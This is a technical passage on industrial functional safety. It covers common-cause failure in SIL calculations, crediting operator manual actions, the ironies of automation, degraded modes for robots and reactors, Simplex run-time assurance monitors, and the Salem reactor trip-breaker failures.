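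((1 − β)λT)² ÷ 3 + βλT ÷ 2

If β is 10%, independent failures contribute 0.00008 and shared ones 0.00088, for a total of about 0.00096, so shared causes account for about nine tenths of the risk. A third identical channel would therefore help little, but halving β, perhaps by buying the second valve from another maker, would nearly halve the total.

The figure of 0.00096 is barely within the SIL 3 range, and a β of 10.5% would put it outside. Few engineers can know β that precisely. Part 6 of the standard (IEC, 2010) gives a method for estimating the effect of hardware-related common causes, but the 61508 Association observes that engineers typically adopt the most cautious value without a proper evaluation.

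The Association's example has three pressure sensors, a duplicated controller and two valves. Its total probability of failure on demand is 0.0013. The valves contribute about 80% of this and the controller less than 1%, so money spent on a better controller would be wasted. After raising β for the sensors and parts of the controller and allowing for incomplete tests, the Association gets 0.0034. This lowers the risk reduction factor from 777 to 295, and 295 is probably closer to what a real plant achieves.

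### What the calculation leaves out

These formulas concern random hardware failures, which come from wear and other physical degradation. A systematic failure has a definite cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation can remove. If the specification for the gas vessel gives the wrong pressure limit, both channels will act too late every time, and the calculated 0.00096 does not account for this error. Schäbe gives the example of equipment that cannot withstand the high voltage of a railway's power supply. It fails as soon as it is exposed to that voltage, whatever its failure rate in the laboratory.

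IEC acknowledges that engineers generally cannot quantify the probability of systematic failures, but it allows them to claim that a function meets its target if they have met all the requirements of the standard. Those requirements include rules for how people work, such as a normative annex for selecting software techniques and requirements for specification, module and integration testing, verification and modification. Schäbe says that groups of experts compiled such measures from experience so that engineers could neglect systematic failures compared with random ones. The claim that a SIL 3 function meets its target therefore depends on a calculation for the hardware and on professional consensus for everything else.

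Two further restrictions apply even when the calculated figure meets the target. The first is architectural. As Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous* explains, the design must also meet limits on fault tolerance and on the "safe failure fraction", which is the share of all failures that are either safe or detected. This fraction is about two thirds for the valves in the 61508 Association's example. Depending on the fraction and the SIL, a designer may have to add a second channel even though the data for one look excellent.

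The other restriction is systematic capability, which IEC introduced in the 2010 edition. It grades the confidence that a component is free enough of systematic faults for a given SIL. Two identical controllers can bring the hardware figure into the SIL 3 range, but they still share any defects in software written to a lower standard. The factor β does not cover these defects because IEC's method deals with shared hardware causes. Reactor designers treat them as a separate hazard.

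Human error gets less attention. IEC notes that a person can be part of a safety-related system but does not consider the related design requirements in detail. The 0.0088 for the gas vessel covers only what happens after the operator presses the button, and it hardly matters if the operator overlooks one alarm in ten. Hauke and colleagues add that awkward designs lead people to misuse or bypass safety devices.

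Voting on the main parts of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026. The edition distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that its components achieve. It also sets independence requirements for the people who check the work and clarifies how far the standard covers AI software. The new hardware part has requirements on common-cause failures, and the new software part requires regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change).

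### Whether software can have a failure rate

Some engineers argue that software should not be given a failure rate because its failures are not random. Software does not wear out, and a program that mishandles a certain input will mishandle it every time. IEC 61508 accordingly classes all software failures as systematic.

*Modes of Operation* rejects this conclusion because even a program that responds in a fixed way can receive its inputs at random. Suppose the controller on the gas vessel miscalculates only when two sensor readings arrive within the same millisecond. The defect is permanent, but the failures occur at irregular times, and an observer can estimate their frequency. Schäbe makes the same point about systematic hardware failures, which appear at random times because their triggers do.

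The reply is sound, but the resulting rate depends on both the program and its environment. If a new sensor sends readings twice as often, the rate changes even though the code is the same. The low-demand column of the SIL table raises another difficulty. IEC defines the average probability of failure on demand as the share of time a system is unavailable. By this definition, software that restarts between demands is always available, but it may still give the wrong answer. The chapter concludes that this average and the probability of a wrong response are different quantities. For continuous operation, however, the failure rate in the statistical model matches IEC's measure exactly.

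A low failure rate is harder to prove than to define. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ therefore takes about 3 ÷ λ hours without a failure. For the upper limit of SIL 1 in continuous operation, this is 300,000 hours, which 35 machines can accumulate in a year. For SIL 4, it is 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years on a single machine. In low-demand mode, it takes about 300 correct responses without a failure to show that the failure probability is below 0.01, and 30,000 to show that it is below 0.0001.

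IEC does provide for this kind of evidence in an informative annex to the 2010 edition, which covers estimating the integrity of existing software and includes a table of the operating history needed for each SIL. A widely used controller could plausibly qualify for the lower levels. Few products will have run long enough under comparable conditions to qualify for the higher ones, which is a good reason for IEC to rely on rigorous development. The history also applies only to the version that produced it. According to the chapter, changed software counts as a new item, so a manufacturer that corrects a defect has to start the count again or show why the old evidence still holds.

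## Human-factors requirements for manual action

The reliability calculation for the gas vessel starts when the operator presses the button. Before that, the operator has to notice an alarm, diagnose the problem, decide to shut off the gas and reach the button. Afterwards, someone has to confirm that the pressure is falling. An engineer who relies on this sequence treats the person as another component between the sensor and the valve, with an input, a processing time and an error rate. Human factors is the study of how people perform in such systems and the use of that knowledge to design equipment and jobs.

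### From the alarm to the confirmed action

Suppose an alarm sounds at 8 bar, the vessel may burst at 10 bar, and a failed pressure control lets the pressure rise by 0.2 bar a minute. The operator has 10 minutes to respond, minus the time the valve takes to close. Lowering the alarm setting to 7 bar would add 5 minutes, but the alarm might then sound during ordinary fluctuations, and operators tend to stop reacting to an alarm that is usually false.

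The international standard for such alarms is IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). It covers the allowable response time and divides the operator's task into detecting, diagnosing and responding. Under the standard, a plant owner writes an "alarm philosophy", the site's rules for alarms, then justifies each alarm, sets its threshold and gives it a priority. The International Society of Automation has its own standard, ISA-18.2. Wilde Analysis' *EEMUA Publications* describes ISA-18.2 and the 2015 edition of the IEC standard as aligned with EEMUA 191, a guide that an association of industrial equipment users first published in 1999. According to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024), the guide's fourth edition adds material on remote sites, where the person answering the alarm may be far from the valve.

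An alarm setting can determine whether a procedure is feasible. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a reactor unit where keeping the emergency cooling pumps supplied with water required more than ten manual actions besides the automatic valve movements. The operators were to begin when an alarm signalled a low level in the storage tank, and the alarm level was chosen to give them a certain amount of time.

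How well operators diagnose a problem and decide what to do depends largely on the control room. NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), a chapter of its staff's plan for reviewing licence applications, refers reviewers to NUREG-0700 for detailed criteria on displays, controls, alarms, computer-based procedures and communication systems. ISO 11064 covers the ergonomic design of control centres more generally.

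The NRC published separate guidance in 2007, NUREG-1852, for controls outside the control room that workers must reach during a fire. Under this guidance, plants should keep keys, ladders and flashlights in fixed, known places, and should not rely on anyone who would be fighting the same fire.

To confirm an action, the operator needs evidence of its effect. NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide to reviewing the whole design process, asks designers to identify which readings show that a function is available, operating and achieving its purpose. At the gas vessel, a lamp that lights when someone presses the button shows none of these. A flow meter in the feed line would show that the valve has closed, and the pressure gauge would show whether closing it has helped.

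### Which tasks people should have

Function allocation is the step in which designers decide what people do and what the automation does. NUREG-0711 distinguishes five levels:

- manual control
- shared operation, in which each performs part of the function
- operation by consent, in which the automation takes control when a person tells it to
- operation by exception, in which the automation acts alone except in predefined situations
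- fully automatic control

The NRC accepts a very short response time, constant repetition or a need for great precision as reasons to automate a function. For instance, an action that must follow a pump failure within seconds should probably be automatic. Reasons to give a function to people include the need for knowledge and judgement, keeping them aware of what the plant is doing, and preventing boredom. A designer may therefore leave people a task that could be automated so that they are better prepared for tasks that require a person.

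When designers divide functions between people and automation, they must also count the work that automation creates. People have to monitor automatic functions, detect their failures and take over when necessary. The NRC asks designers to add up all the tasks they have assigned to people. An operator who can easily answer a pressure alarm may be unable to do so while restarting a failed pump.

### Time available and time required

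The owner of a US reactor may want to "credit" a manual action, which means relying on it in the safety analysis. The owner must then show that the crew can finish in time:

time required + margin < time available

The time available comes from an analysis of the plant, which might calculate how long the fuel stays covered with water. To estimate the time required, analysts add up the times for small steps such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure and starting a pump, and allow for diagnosis, communication and walking. They can use interviews, mock-ups, computer models or expert panels. They must assume only the alarms and controls that would still work in the accident, and the smallest crew the plant's licence allows unless they can justify the timely arrival of more people.

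A standard from the American Nuclear Society is another permitted source. NRC warns that the time intervals in the 1994 edition were validated with analogue controls and may not suit newer ones. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), sets out methods for calculating, validating and tracking the times.

The margin covers uncertainty. One acceptable margin is the longest time the crew would need to recover from any single plausible mistake. If the margin is under 30 minutes, NRC staff look more closely, and the people checking the estimate should use at least two methods. These people must not be the ones who made the estimate.

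Trained crews then perform the action in real time on a simulator that reproduces the plant. At an operating plant, every crew takes part. The crews' average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available. If the crews do not meet these limits, the owner has to change the design or the procedure. The NRC suggests considering automation if no manual strategy works.

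NUREG-1852 gives an example, with times in minutes, of a fire that threatens to open relief valves and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A worker must pull fuses to keep the valves shut.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Detect and locate the fire | 5 |
| Assign a worker and hand over the procedure | 1 |
| Walk to the cabinet | 1 |
| Find and pull the fuses | 1 |
| Report to the control room | 1 |
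| **Time required in the demonstration** | **9** |
| Margin | 9 |
| **Time required with margin** | **18** |
| **Time available** | **20** |

The margin came from six experts. NRC asked them how much longer the job might take in a real fire, where the worker might be wearing breathing apparatus, wading through water from the hoses or looking for a misplaced tool. Their first answers ranged from 1 to 30 extra minutes. After discussion, the range narrowed to between 9 and 18 extra minutes, and the group was converging on doubling the demonstrated time. Doubling gives a total of 18 minutes, which is acceptable. But two of the six final answers, 12 and 18 extra minutes, give totals of 21 and 27 minutes, which are not, so whether the job passes depends on whose estimate the analyst uses.

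NRC included the exercise to illustrate the reasoning and does not require a factor of two. Its staff would have preferred measurements, but they searched and found no data they could use directly. They knew of an extreme case in which a complex job estimated at 30 minutes took nearly 90 in a fairly realistic demonstration. Preparing a case for such actions can take a lot of work. *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, one plant's evaluation under this guidance, is 98 pages long and includes photographs of the equipment workers would have to handle.

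### How much an operator's response counts for

Process plants use a simpler rule that limits the risk reduction an owner may claim for a person answering an alarm. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* sets the threshold at a factor of 10. Up to that factor, the alarm is a "low integrity" function, but it still needs more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than an ordinary alarm. Above it, the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together count as a safety instrumented system and must meet IEC 61511.

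At the gas vessel, an operator's response that reduces risk by a factor of 10 could replace the relief valve, provided that the alarm and the automatic shutdown use separate sensors.

The factor of 10 applies to the whole chain, so an operator who responds correctly nine times in ten does not quite earn it. With the equipment's earlier failure probability of 0.0088, the chain fails on this share of demands:

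1 − (0.9 × 0.9912) = 0.108

That is a factor of about 9. A factor of 100 would require the operator to miss no more than about one alarm in 800, and few plants could prove such reliability. HSE does not specify a reliability figure for operators. It cautions that methods for estimating human error, such as the widely used HEART technique, require expertise and are easy to misapply.

One method, known as HCR/ORE, draws on experiments that timed reactor crews. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* gives its formula for the probability that a crew does not respond in time:

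P = 1 − Φ(ln(T ÷ T½) ÷ σ)

T is the time available minus the time needed to carry out the action, T½ is the crews' median response time, and σ measures how widely their response times vary. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the fuse example, T is 20 − 4 = 16 minutes, and T½ can be taken as the 5 minutes for locating the fire. The probability of responding too late is 0.01 if σ is 0.5 and 0.07 if σ is 0.8. The median response time is the same in both cases, so timing a single crew cannot distinguish them. The formula covers only late responses, not errors such as pulling the wrong fuses.

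### The ironies of automation

All these estimates assume that the operator still knows how to do the job. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automation undermines this assumption. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. These tend to be the hardest tasks, and the operator now has less practice for them.

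Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that an experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots back and forth. Because physical skill fades without use, an expert who has spent years watching the automation may perform like a beginner after taking over, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the process or from their own clumsy correction. Yet people usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

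Knowledge also fades, and an operator needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has to take over suddenly gets no such preparation, and drivers of automated cars have the same problem.

Citing research from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot monitor a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. If a computer makes decisions faster and using more factors than a person can, the person cannot check them in real time. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies this argument to office work done by AI agents, where a person is supposed to step in when something goes wrong.

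The 1983 paper reports no new experiment on takeovers, and its warning that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators was a forecast. Its reasoning is still convincing, and pilots' loss of manual flying skill is a well-known example of the problem. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) concludes that the problems described in 1983 remain unresolved.

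Bainbridge also proposed remedies. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the automation should do it. Where a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built. For slower failures, operators could keep in practice by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift or by using a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The most successful automation rarely needs manual intervention, so it may require the most spending on operator training. Some reactor designers avoid the problem by crediting no human action.

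In a different reply, *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the field tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although few of its own solutions would work without people's ability to adapt. An error rate for the fuse job counts a worker's failures, but not the times a worker finds the usual route blocked and gets there another way. This is a fair criticism of the calculation, but it does not answer Bainbridge, because people improvise well only with equipment they know.

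The NRC asks owners to monitor whether operators can still perform credited actions in time, and to keep the results on site for inspectors. It does not require regular manual operation or a periodic repeat of the full simulator validation for these actions. Even good monitoring results may overstate how well crews would perform in a real event, because operators expect something to go wrong in a simulator, whereas a real alarm may come after months of uneventful shifts.

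## Degraded modes where stopping is not safe

Bainbridge advised designers to let the automation shut a process down wherever that is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight does not meet those conditions, because without engine power it can only glide, and without power for the flight controls the pilots may be unable to steer it. A two-legged robot falls over when its motors lose power. A patient who cannot breathe unaided can survive only a few minutes after a ventilator stops, and a chemical reactor that generates its own heat keeps getting hotter after the cooling pump stops.

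Cutting the power makes a conveyor safe because the motor creates the hazard. In the other four cases, the powered equipment controls the hazard, so the designer has to work out what will happen once the power is gone, and how soon. The reactor may allow enough time for someone to start a spare pump, but the robot would fall too quickly for anyone to catch it.

### A ladder of modes

For equipment like this, engineers specify a series of degraded modes, each with fewer functions than the one before. For each mode they write down what triggers it, what keeps working, how long it may last, whom it alerts and how the equipment leaves it. Suppose the reactor normally runs at 70 °C with two cooling pumps. Its ladder might look like this:

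| Mode | Entry condition | What keeps working | Time limit | Alert | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced feed | One pump fails | The other pump, the stirrer, half the normal feed | 8 hours | Control room alarm | Up: an operator confirms the repair. Down: 75 °C, a power cut, a second pump failure or the time limit |
| Emergency cooling | Any "down" condition above | Any working pump, a battery-driven stirrer, water from a raised tank; no feed | 45 minutes | Alarm and a call to the supervisor | Up: power and a pump work again, and an operator confirms. Down: 80 °C or the time limit |
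| Quench | Either "down" condition above | A spring-opened valve releases cold liquid that stops the reaction | None | Evacuation alarm | Engineers inspect the reactor |

The eight-hour limit exists because the reactor has lost its redundancy. If a pump fails on average once in 1,000 hours, the remaining one has a 0.8% chance of failing within eight hours. Over a month of running this way, the chance would be about 51%.

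The second limit is the water supply. A 6,000-litre tank that empties at 100 litres a minute lasts an hour, so stopping at 45 minutes leaves 15 minutes of water in reserve while the quench takes effect.

The temperature triggers cover faults that nobody has diagnosed. For example, the power might fail and the valve on the raised tank might stick. If the reactor holds 10 tonnes of liquid with a heat capacity of 4 kJ/kg·°C and the reaction releases 200 kW, the temperature rises by 0.3 °C a minute. It reaches 80 °C after about 33 minutes, which starts the quench before the time limit does. A real reaction would reach 80 °C sooner, because it speeds up as it warms.

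The equipment switches to a more limited mode automatically, but a person must confirm any return to a fuller one, for the same reason that robot cells restrict starts more than stops. The equipment must be able to remain in its final fallback mode without power or attention. Airbus flight-control laws, the minimal risk manoeuvres of automated cars and the staged restart of a power grid follow the same logic.

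### Loss of power or network under the Machinery Regulation

Section 1.2.6 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation covers the loss of a machine's power supply or network connection, its return and any fluctuation in it. None of these may lead to a hazardous situation. The European Union tells manufacturers to pay particular attention to six points:

- the machine must not start unexpectedly
- its parameters must not change in an uncontrolled way that could create a hazard
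- a stop command that someone has already given must still take effect
- no moving part, and no piece the machine is holding, may fall or fly out
- nothing may impede the automatic or manual stopping of moving parts
- protective devices must stay fully effective or give a stop command

The return of a connection deserves as much thought as its loss. A robot arm that carries out a backlog of old commands when it reconnects would violate the first point. A gripper that a spring holds shut would satisfy the fourth. Elsewhere, the regulation lets certain circuits stay live to hold parts after the machine is isolated, provided the manufacturer takes special steps to protect operators.

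Section 1.2.6 does not require a backup battery or specify how long any function must continue. The manufacturer must decide whether to include a battery and how long each function should last, and must state in the instructions the conditions under which the machine stays stable during foreseeable breakdowns. Those conditions are hard to state for a robot that balances on two legs.

### Robots that fall without power

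A fixed robot arm is conventionally considered safe once its joints are braked and its power is off, but a humanoid in that condition may topple. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, prepared with a study group of the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) want designers to assume that any locked pose is unstable. They report that the average humanoid robot is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop.

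Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company added a safety controller that was separate from its humanoid robot, Digit. When communication between the two failed, Digit fell over, so the safety measure had created a new risk. Agility then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which also acts when the link fails. It still kept the robots behind barriers. Barriers also affect the legal question, since a fall is much less hazardous if nobody can be underneath.

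In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot designed to work near people without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that it can stop or sit down when someone comes close. Sitting is a sensible degraded mode because a seated robot has less far to fall. According to the same article, humanoids with legs remain less predictable and riskier around people than similar machines on wheels.

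No published ISO standard covers these machines. When ISO proposed a new one, it noted that its standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and that its standard for personal care robots does not cover industrial sites. In June 2026 the new standard, ISO 25785-1, was a committee draft, open to comments from committee members. Novanta is helping to draft it, and the company's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) gives a three-year timeline from July 2025. That would put publication in mid-2028, about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (2026), a project to adopt the European version, lists that regulation as the related law. Standards bodies therefore seem to intend a harmonised standard,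 but following it will bring no presumption of conformity until the Official Journal cites it.

The robots covered by the draft may fall when they lose power. ISO defines them as robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". The published scope does not limit the force of a fall or specify how far away people must stay. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and leaves the design of complete installations to a second part.

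Even with detailed rules, it would be hard to prove that a robot can keep its balance. Prather and Keller argue that failures per hour, the measure behind SILs and performance levels, fits balance poorly. Whether a robot recovers from a stumble depends on its posture and the floor, and it can fall even when every component works. A success rate per attempt describes this better, but it can still be compared with failures per hour. A robot that stumbles once an hour and recovers 999 times in 1,000 falls once in 1,000 hours. If every fall were dangerous, that would be 1,000 times the highest rate allowed for SIL 2, the grade that ISO 10218 typically requires for an industrial robot's most important safety functions. Prather and Keller found no standard method for testing a balance function.

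### A simple controller behind a complex one

Where the normal controller is too complicated to verify, engineers can back it up with a simpler one. Lui Sha described this arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). He also questioned the common belief that diversity in software makes a system robust, partly because a team that writes three complex programs on a fixed budget can test each of them less.

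A sorting program illustrates the alternative. A fast, complicated routine sorts a list, and a short check tests whether the result is complete and in order. If the check fails, a slow routine that has been proved correct sorts the list again. The user gets the speed of the first routine most of the time and never gets a wrong list. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a general technique for combining the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

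A machine cannot take back a bad movement, so its check has to look ahead. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists three components: a high-performance controller without any safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. They work together as follows:

1. Before operation, engineers establish from which states the safe controller can always keep the machine out of danger.
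2. During operation, the complex controller proposes each action, and the monitor reads the machine's current state.
3. The monitor predicts the worst state that the machine could reach before a switch at the next check would take effect.
4. If the safe controller could still recover from that state, the complex controller stays in charge. Otherwise, the monitor switches now.
5. The safe controller brings the machine well inside the boundary, then either hands control back or ends the operation.

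Engineers can make the prediction with reachability analysis, which calculates every state the machine could reach within a short time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller does not have to do the same job as the complex one. For example, a drone that delivers parcels may have a safe controller that can only climb and hover.

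Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. The standards body ASTM International wrote it into practice F3269, first for drones in 2017 and then for aircraft more generally in 2021. The practice lets a developer use a function that is too complex for ordinary certification if a monitor and a recovery function of higher assurance keep its behaviour within bounds.

### How early the switch must happen

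Suppose the parcel drone must stay above a certain minimum height. The monitor has to switch while the drone is still at least this far above it:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b + e

Here v is the speed of descent and t is the total delay from the dangerous state to the first effect of the safe controller. During the delay, the complex controller may still accelerate the drone downwards at a rate a. The safe controller then slows the descent at a rate b. The possible error in the measured height is e.

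Take a descent of 6 metres per second and a delay of 0.4 seconds, made up of 0.1 between checks, 0.1 for the calculation and 0.2 for the switch and the motors. Let a be 2 and b be 3 metres per second squared, with a height error of 1.5 metres:

d = 2.4 + 0.16 + 7.71 + 1.5 = 11.8 metres

At its current speed, the drone would reach the minimum height in about two more seconds. Stopping the descent would take longer, with a delay of up to 0.4 seconds after the switch command and then up to 2.3 seconds of braking. Doubling the delay would increase the distance to 16.6 metres, and doubling the speed would increase it to 33.8 metres.

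The monitor may intervene when the complex controller was about to slow down anyway. If the controller normally brakes at 10 metres above the limit, the monitor will interrupt every descent, even when nothing is wrong. To avoid this, the developer can shorten the delay or make the drone descend more slowly, but lowering the threshold alone would give up the guarantee.

### Where the pattern breaks down

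An altimeter can measure the distance to a height limit, but a robot working among people must locate them, and it may depend on a learned vision model to do so. If the monitor uses the same model, it will miss the same person the controller misses. Duplicating the model helps little because learned components often share design faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes. The paper extends Simplex to perception, using a different, verifiable method to cross-check what the learned model detects.

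*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* extends the pattern to machines that use foundation models, which are large AI models trained for many tasks. Its proposed monitor uses a symbolic description of the surroundings, estimates of uncertainty and a record of past actions. These are weaker evidence than a height reading because software has to infer the description, and a model that interprets a scene wrongly may also estimate its uncertainty wrongly.

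The Machinery Regulation requires the control systems of machines whose behaviour evolves by itself to keep them within their defined task and movement space. Learning must not change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. A learned controller may therefore improve how a robot moves, but it may not relax the monitor's limits if that could endanger someone.

The pattern also depends on a recovery simple enough to verify. Climbing and hovering may qualify, but regaining balance on two legs requires sensing, planning and coordinated movement. The robot must also react quickly. In a simple pendulum model with its mass 0.9 metres above the floor, a tenth of a second's delay increases the lean by about 40%. Prather and Keller add that movements such as a recoil may create new hazards, and that most safety standards forbid a stop that does so. Slowing down or sitting before balance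 is in doubt is often more practical, because a simple recovery is still available.

Switching rapidly between two controllers may make a machine unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own. To prevent this, designers can require a minimum time in each mode, or a wider margin for handing control back than for taking it away. For example, a drone might switch controllers at 12 metres above its minimum altitude and switch back only at 20 metres above it.

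At ten checks a second, the monitor makes 36,000 checks an hour, so even one false alarm in 100,000 checks would interrupt the drone about every three hours. Neural Simplex, a version for neural-network controllers, reduces unnecessary switches by passing some information from the safe controller to the complex one. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) instead constructs the safe region during operation to suit the current context. This could avoid the wide margin that a fixed region needs for the worst load and weather, but the software that constructs the region then needs verifying too.

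When several machines operate in one place, Distributed Simplex gives each its own monitor and fallback, and the safety of the group has to follow from these local guarantees. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes this as substantially harder than checking one controller, because engineers must also reason about how the machines' decisions interact. For example, two drones can collide even if each is correctly following its safe controller by climbing away from the ground.

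## Manual reactor trip and diverse actuation in nuclear plants

A reactor trip, also called a scram, inserts neutron-absorbing control rods into the core and ends the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel still gives off heat from radioactive decay, at first about 6 or 7% of full power. Each of the two reactors at Limerick in Pennsylvania can produce 3,515 megawatts of heat, so more than 200 megawatts would remain just after a trip. Pumps and valves have to keep removing this heat. Operators can start both the trip and the emergency cooling by hand. Much of the regulation described here aims to prevent a single fault from disabling both the automatic system and the manual controls.

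### From the sensors to the rods

In a pressurised water reactor, an automatic trip takes five steps:

1. Several separate channels of sensors measure quantities such as the water level in the steam generators.
2. Each channel compares its reading with a limit and votes for a trip if the reading is beyond it.
3. Voting logic counts the votes and decides whether to trip.
4. The logic signals two circuit breakers to open. They sit in series on the line that powers the mechanisms holding up the rods.
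5. Without that power, the rods fall into the core.

Many plants trip the reactor when two of four channels agree, so one dead channel cannot block a trip and one false reading cannot cause one. Opening either trip breaker drops the control rods. Loss of power also drops them, so the design is fail-safe against a power cut, but a trip signal cannot drop the rods if both breakers stick shut.

Limerick has boiling water reactors, in which hydraulic pressure must drive the control rods in from below. According to NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), which approves a new protection system, each group of rods has an "A" and a "B" solenoid, and the rods go in (a scram) when both lose power. A trip signal from division 1 or 3 of the protection system switches off A, and one from division 2 or 4 switches off B. Signals from divisions 1 and 3 alone therefore do not cause a scram,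 because B still has power.

The manual switch works best if it joins this chain near the end, because a button that only gave the software another input would be useless if the software had failed. At the Salem plant in New Jersey, the switch acted directly on the trip breakers. At Limerick, wires run from the scram buttons to the units that power the solenoids, bypassing all the software.

### What the rules require

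The NRC's regulations adopt IEEE 603, a standard for nuclear safety systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, although some older plants follow its predecessor, IEEE 279. Under IEEE 603, operators must be able to start each automatic protective action from the control room with few movements and minimal equipment. Once started, a protective action must run to completion, and only a deliberate operator action may return the equipment to normal. The latch and separate reset on a machine's emergency stop serve a similar purpose.

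Regulatory Guide 1.62 describes a method the NRC accepts for providing manual controls. According to the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the guide covers both manual controls that are part of an automatic safety system and controls that are diverse from it. Operators can use a control within the system to act before readings reach their limits, but they need a diverse control if the system itself has failed.

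US regulations also provide for a trip that fails altogether. Engineers call this an "anticipated transient without scram", meaning that a fairly common disturbance occurs and the rods stay out. For boiling water reactors, section 50.62 of the NRC's regulations requires:

- another way of inserting the rods, diverse and independent from the trip system all the way from the sensor output to the final device
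- a system that can inject dissolved boron, a neutron absorber, with an effect at least equal to 86 gallons a minute of a 13% solution in a vessel of a given size
- equipment that automatically stops the pumps circulating water through the core, which lowers the reactor's power

Boron injection must also start automatically at plants whose construction permits were issued after 26 July 1984, and at older plants that already had this feature. Pressurised water reactors need different equipment, including a diverse way to start the auxiliary feedwater pumps and stop the turbine. The regulation relies mainly on automatic equipment because operators may have little time to notice that the rods have not moved.

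### The Salem failures

The NRC was still working on this regulation when the automatic trip at Salem 1 failed twice in four days. On 22 February 1983, the reactor was starting up and had reached 20% power. NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis of both events, reports that the plant lost part of its electrical supply while switching between sources. The water level in the steam generators fell quickly. The protection system correctly signalled a trip, but both breakers stayed shut. About three seconds later, operators responding to the falling levels tripped the reactor by hand. Emergency water injection started, a coolant pump stopped for no apparent reason, and two relief valves opened to limit the pressure. The cooling system was not damaged.

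Investigators concentrated on why the operators had tripped the reactor manually, and missed the failure of the automatic trip. The plant started up again, and on 25 February, at 12% power, the steam generator level fell too low and both breakers again stayed shut. The operators tripped the reactor 25 seconds later by this account, or about 30 seconds according to NRC's *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*. Investigators did not discover that the breakers had also failed on the 22nd until they reviewed this second event.

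Each breaker had an undervoltage device, which opened it when the device's coil lost current, and a shunt coil, which opened it when the coil received current. The automatic signal went only to the undervoltage devices, whose latches had jammed. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance. The manual switch operated both the undervoltage devices and the shunt coils, and the shunt coils opened the breakers.

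The undervoltage device was the fail-safe one, since a cut wire or a dead power supply would have tripped it, but this did not protect against a jammed latch. The device that worked was the shunt coil, which needed power. If the manual switch had acted only through the undervoltage devices, pressing it would probably not have tripped the reactor.

The NRC later estimated how likely each event was to lead to core damage. Its analysts treated the automatic trip as failed and assumed a 10% chance that the operators would not trip the reactor manually. Damage would then follow if the plant could not limit the pressure (0.0088), if the auxiliary feedwater was inadequate (0.0043) or if emergency boron injection failed (0.0099):

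0.1 × (0.0088 + 0.0043 + 0.0099) = 0.0023

That is about 1 in 430 for each event. Without a manual trip, the result would have been ten times higher, but that factor follows directly from the assumed 10%. The model may also overstate the danger because it did not account for the reactor's low power.

### What changed after Salem

The NRC had already issued two bulletins and a circular warning plant owners about closely related breaker problems, and owners had reported cases in which one breaker of a pair failed. On 25 February itself, the NRC issued another bulletin. Of the 50 facilities that had to act on it, only two sites besides Salem reported malfunctions of the undervoltage devices.

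In July 1983 the NRC sent broader requirements to all reactor owners, which NRC lists in detail. Owners had to:

- analyse every unscheduled shutdown before restarting, and be able to record the data this takes
- classify all parts needed for a trip as safety-related, including in work orders and spare-parts records, and keep the manufacturers' instructions up to date
- test safety equipment after maintenance, before returning it to service
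- show that they had a preventive maintenance programme for the trip breakers
- make the automatic signal energise the shunt coils as well, at plants designed by Westinghouse or Babcock & Wilcox
- test the trip system during operation, including separate tests of its diverse trip features

The separate tests matter because Salem's manual switch operated both devices at once. If the breaker opens when a technician uses such a switch, at least one device works, but the other may have been stuck for years. The wiring change was also worthwhile at plants with no history of trouble, because it gives an automatic trip a second way to open the breaker when maintenance has been poor.

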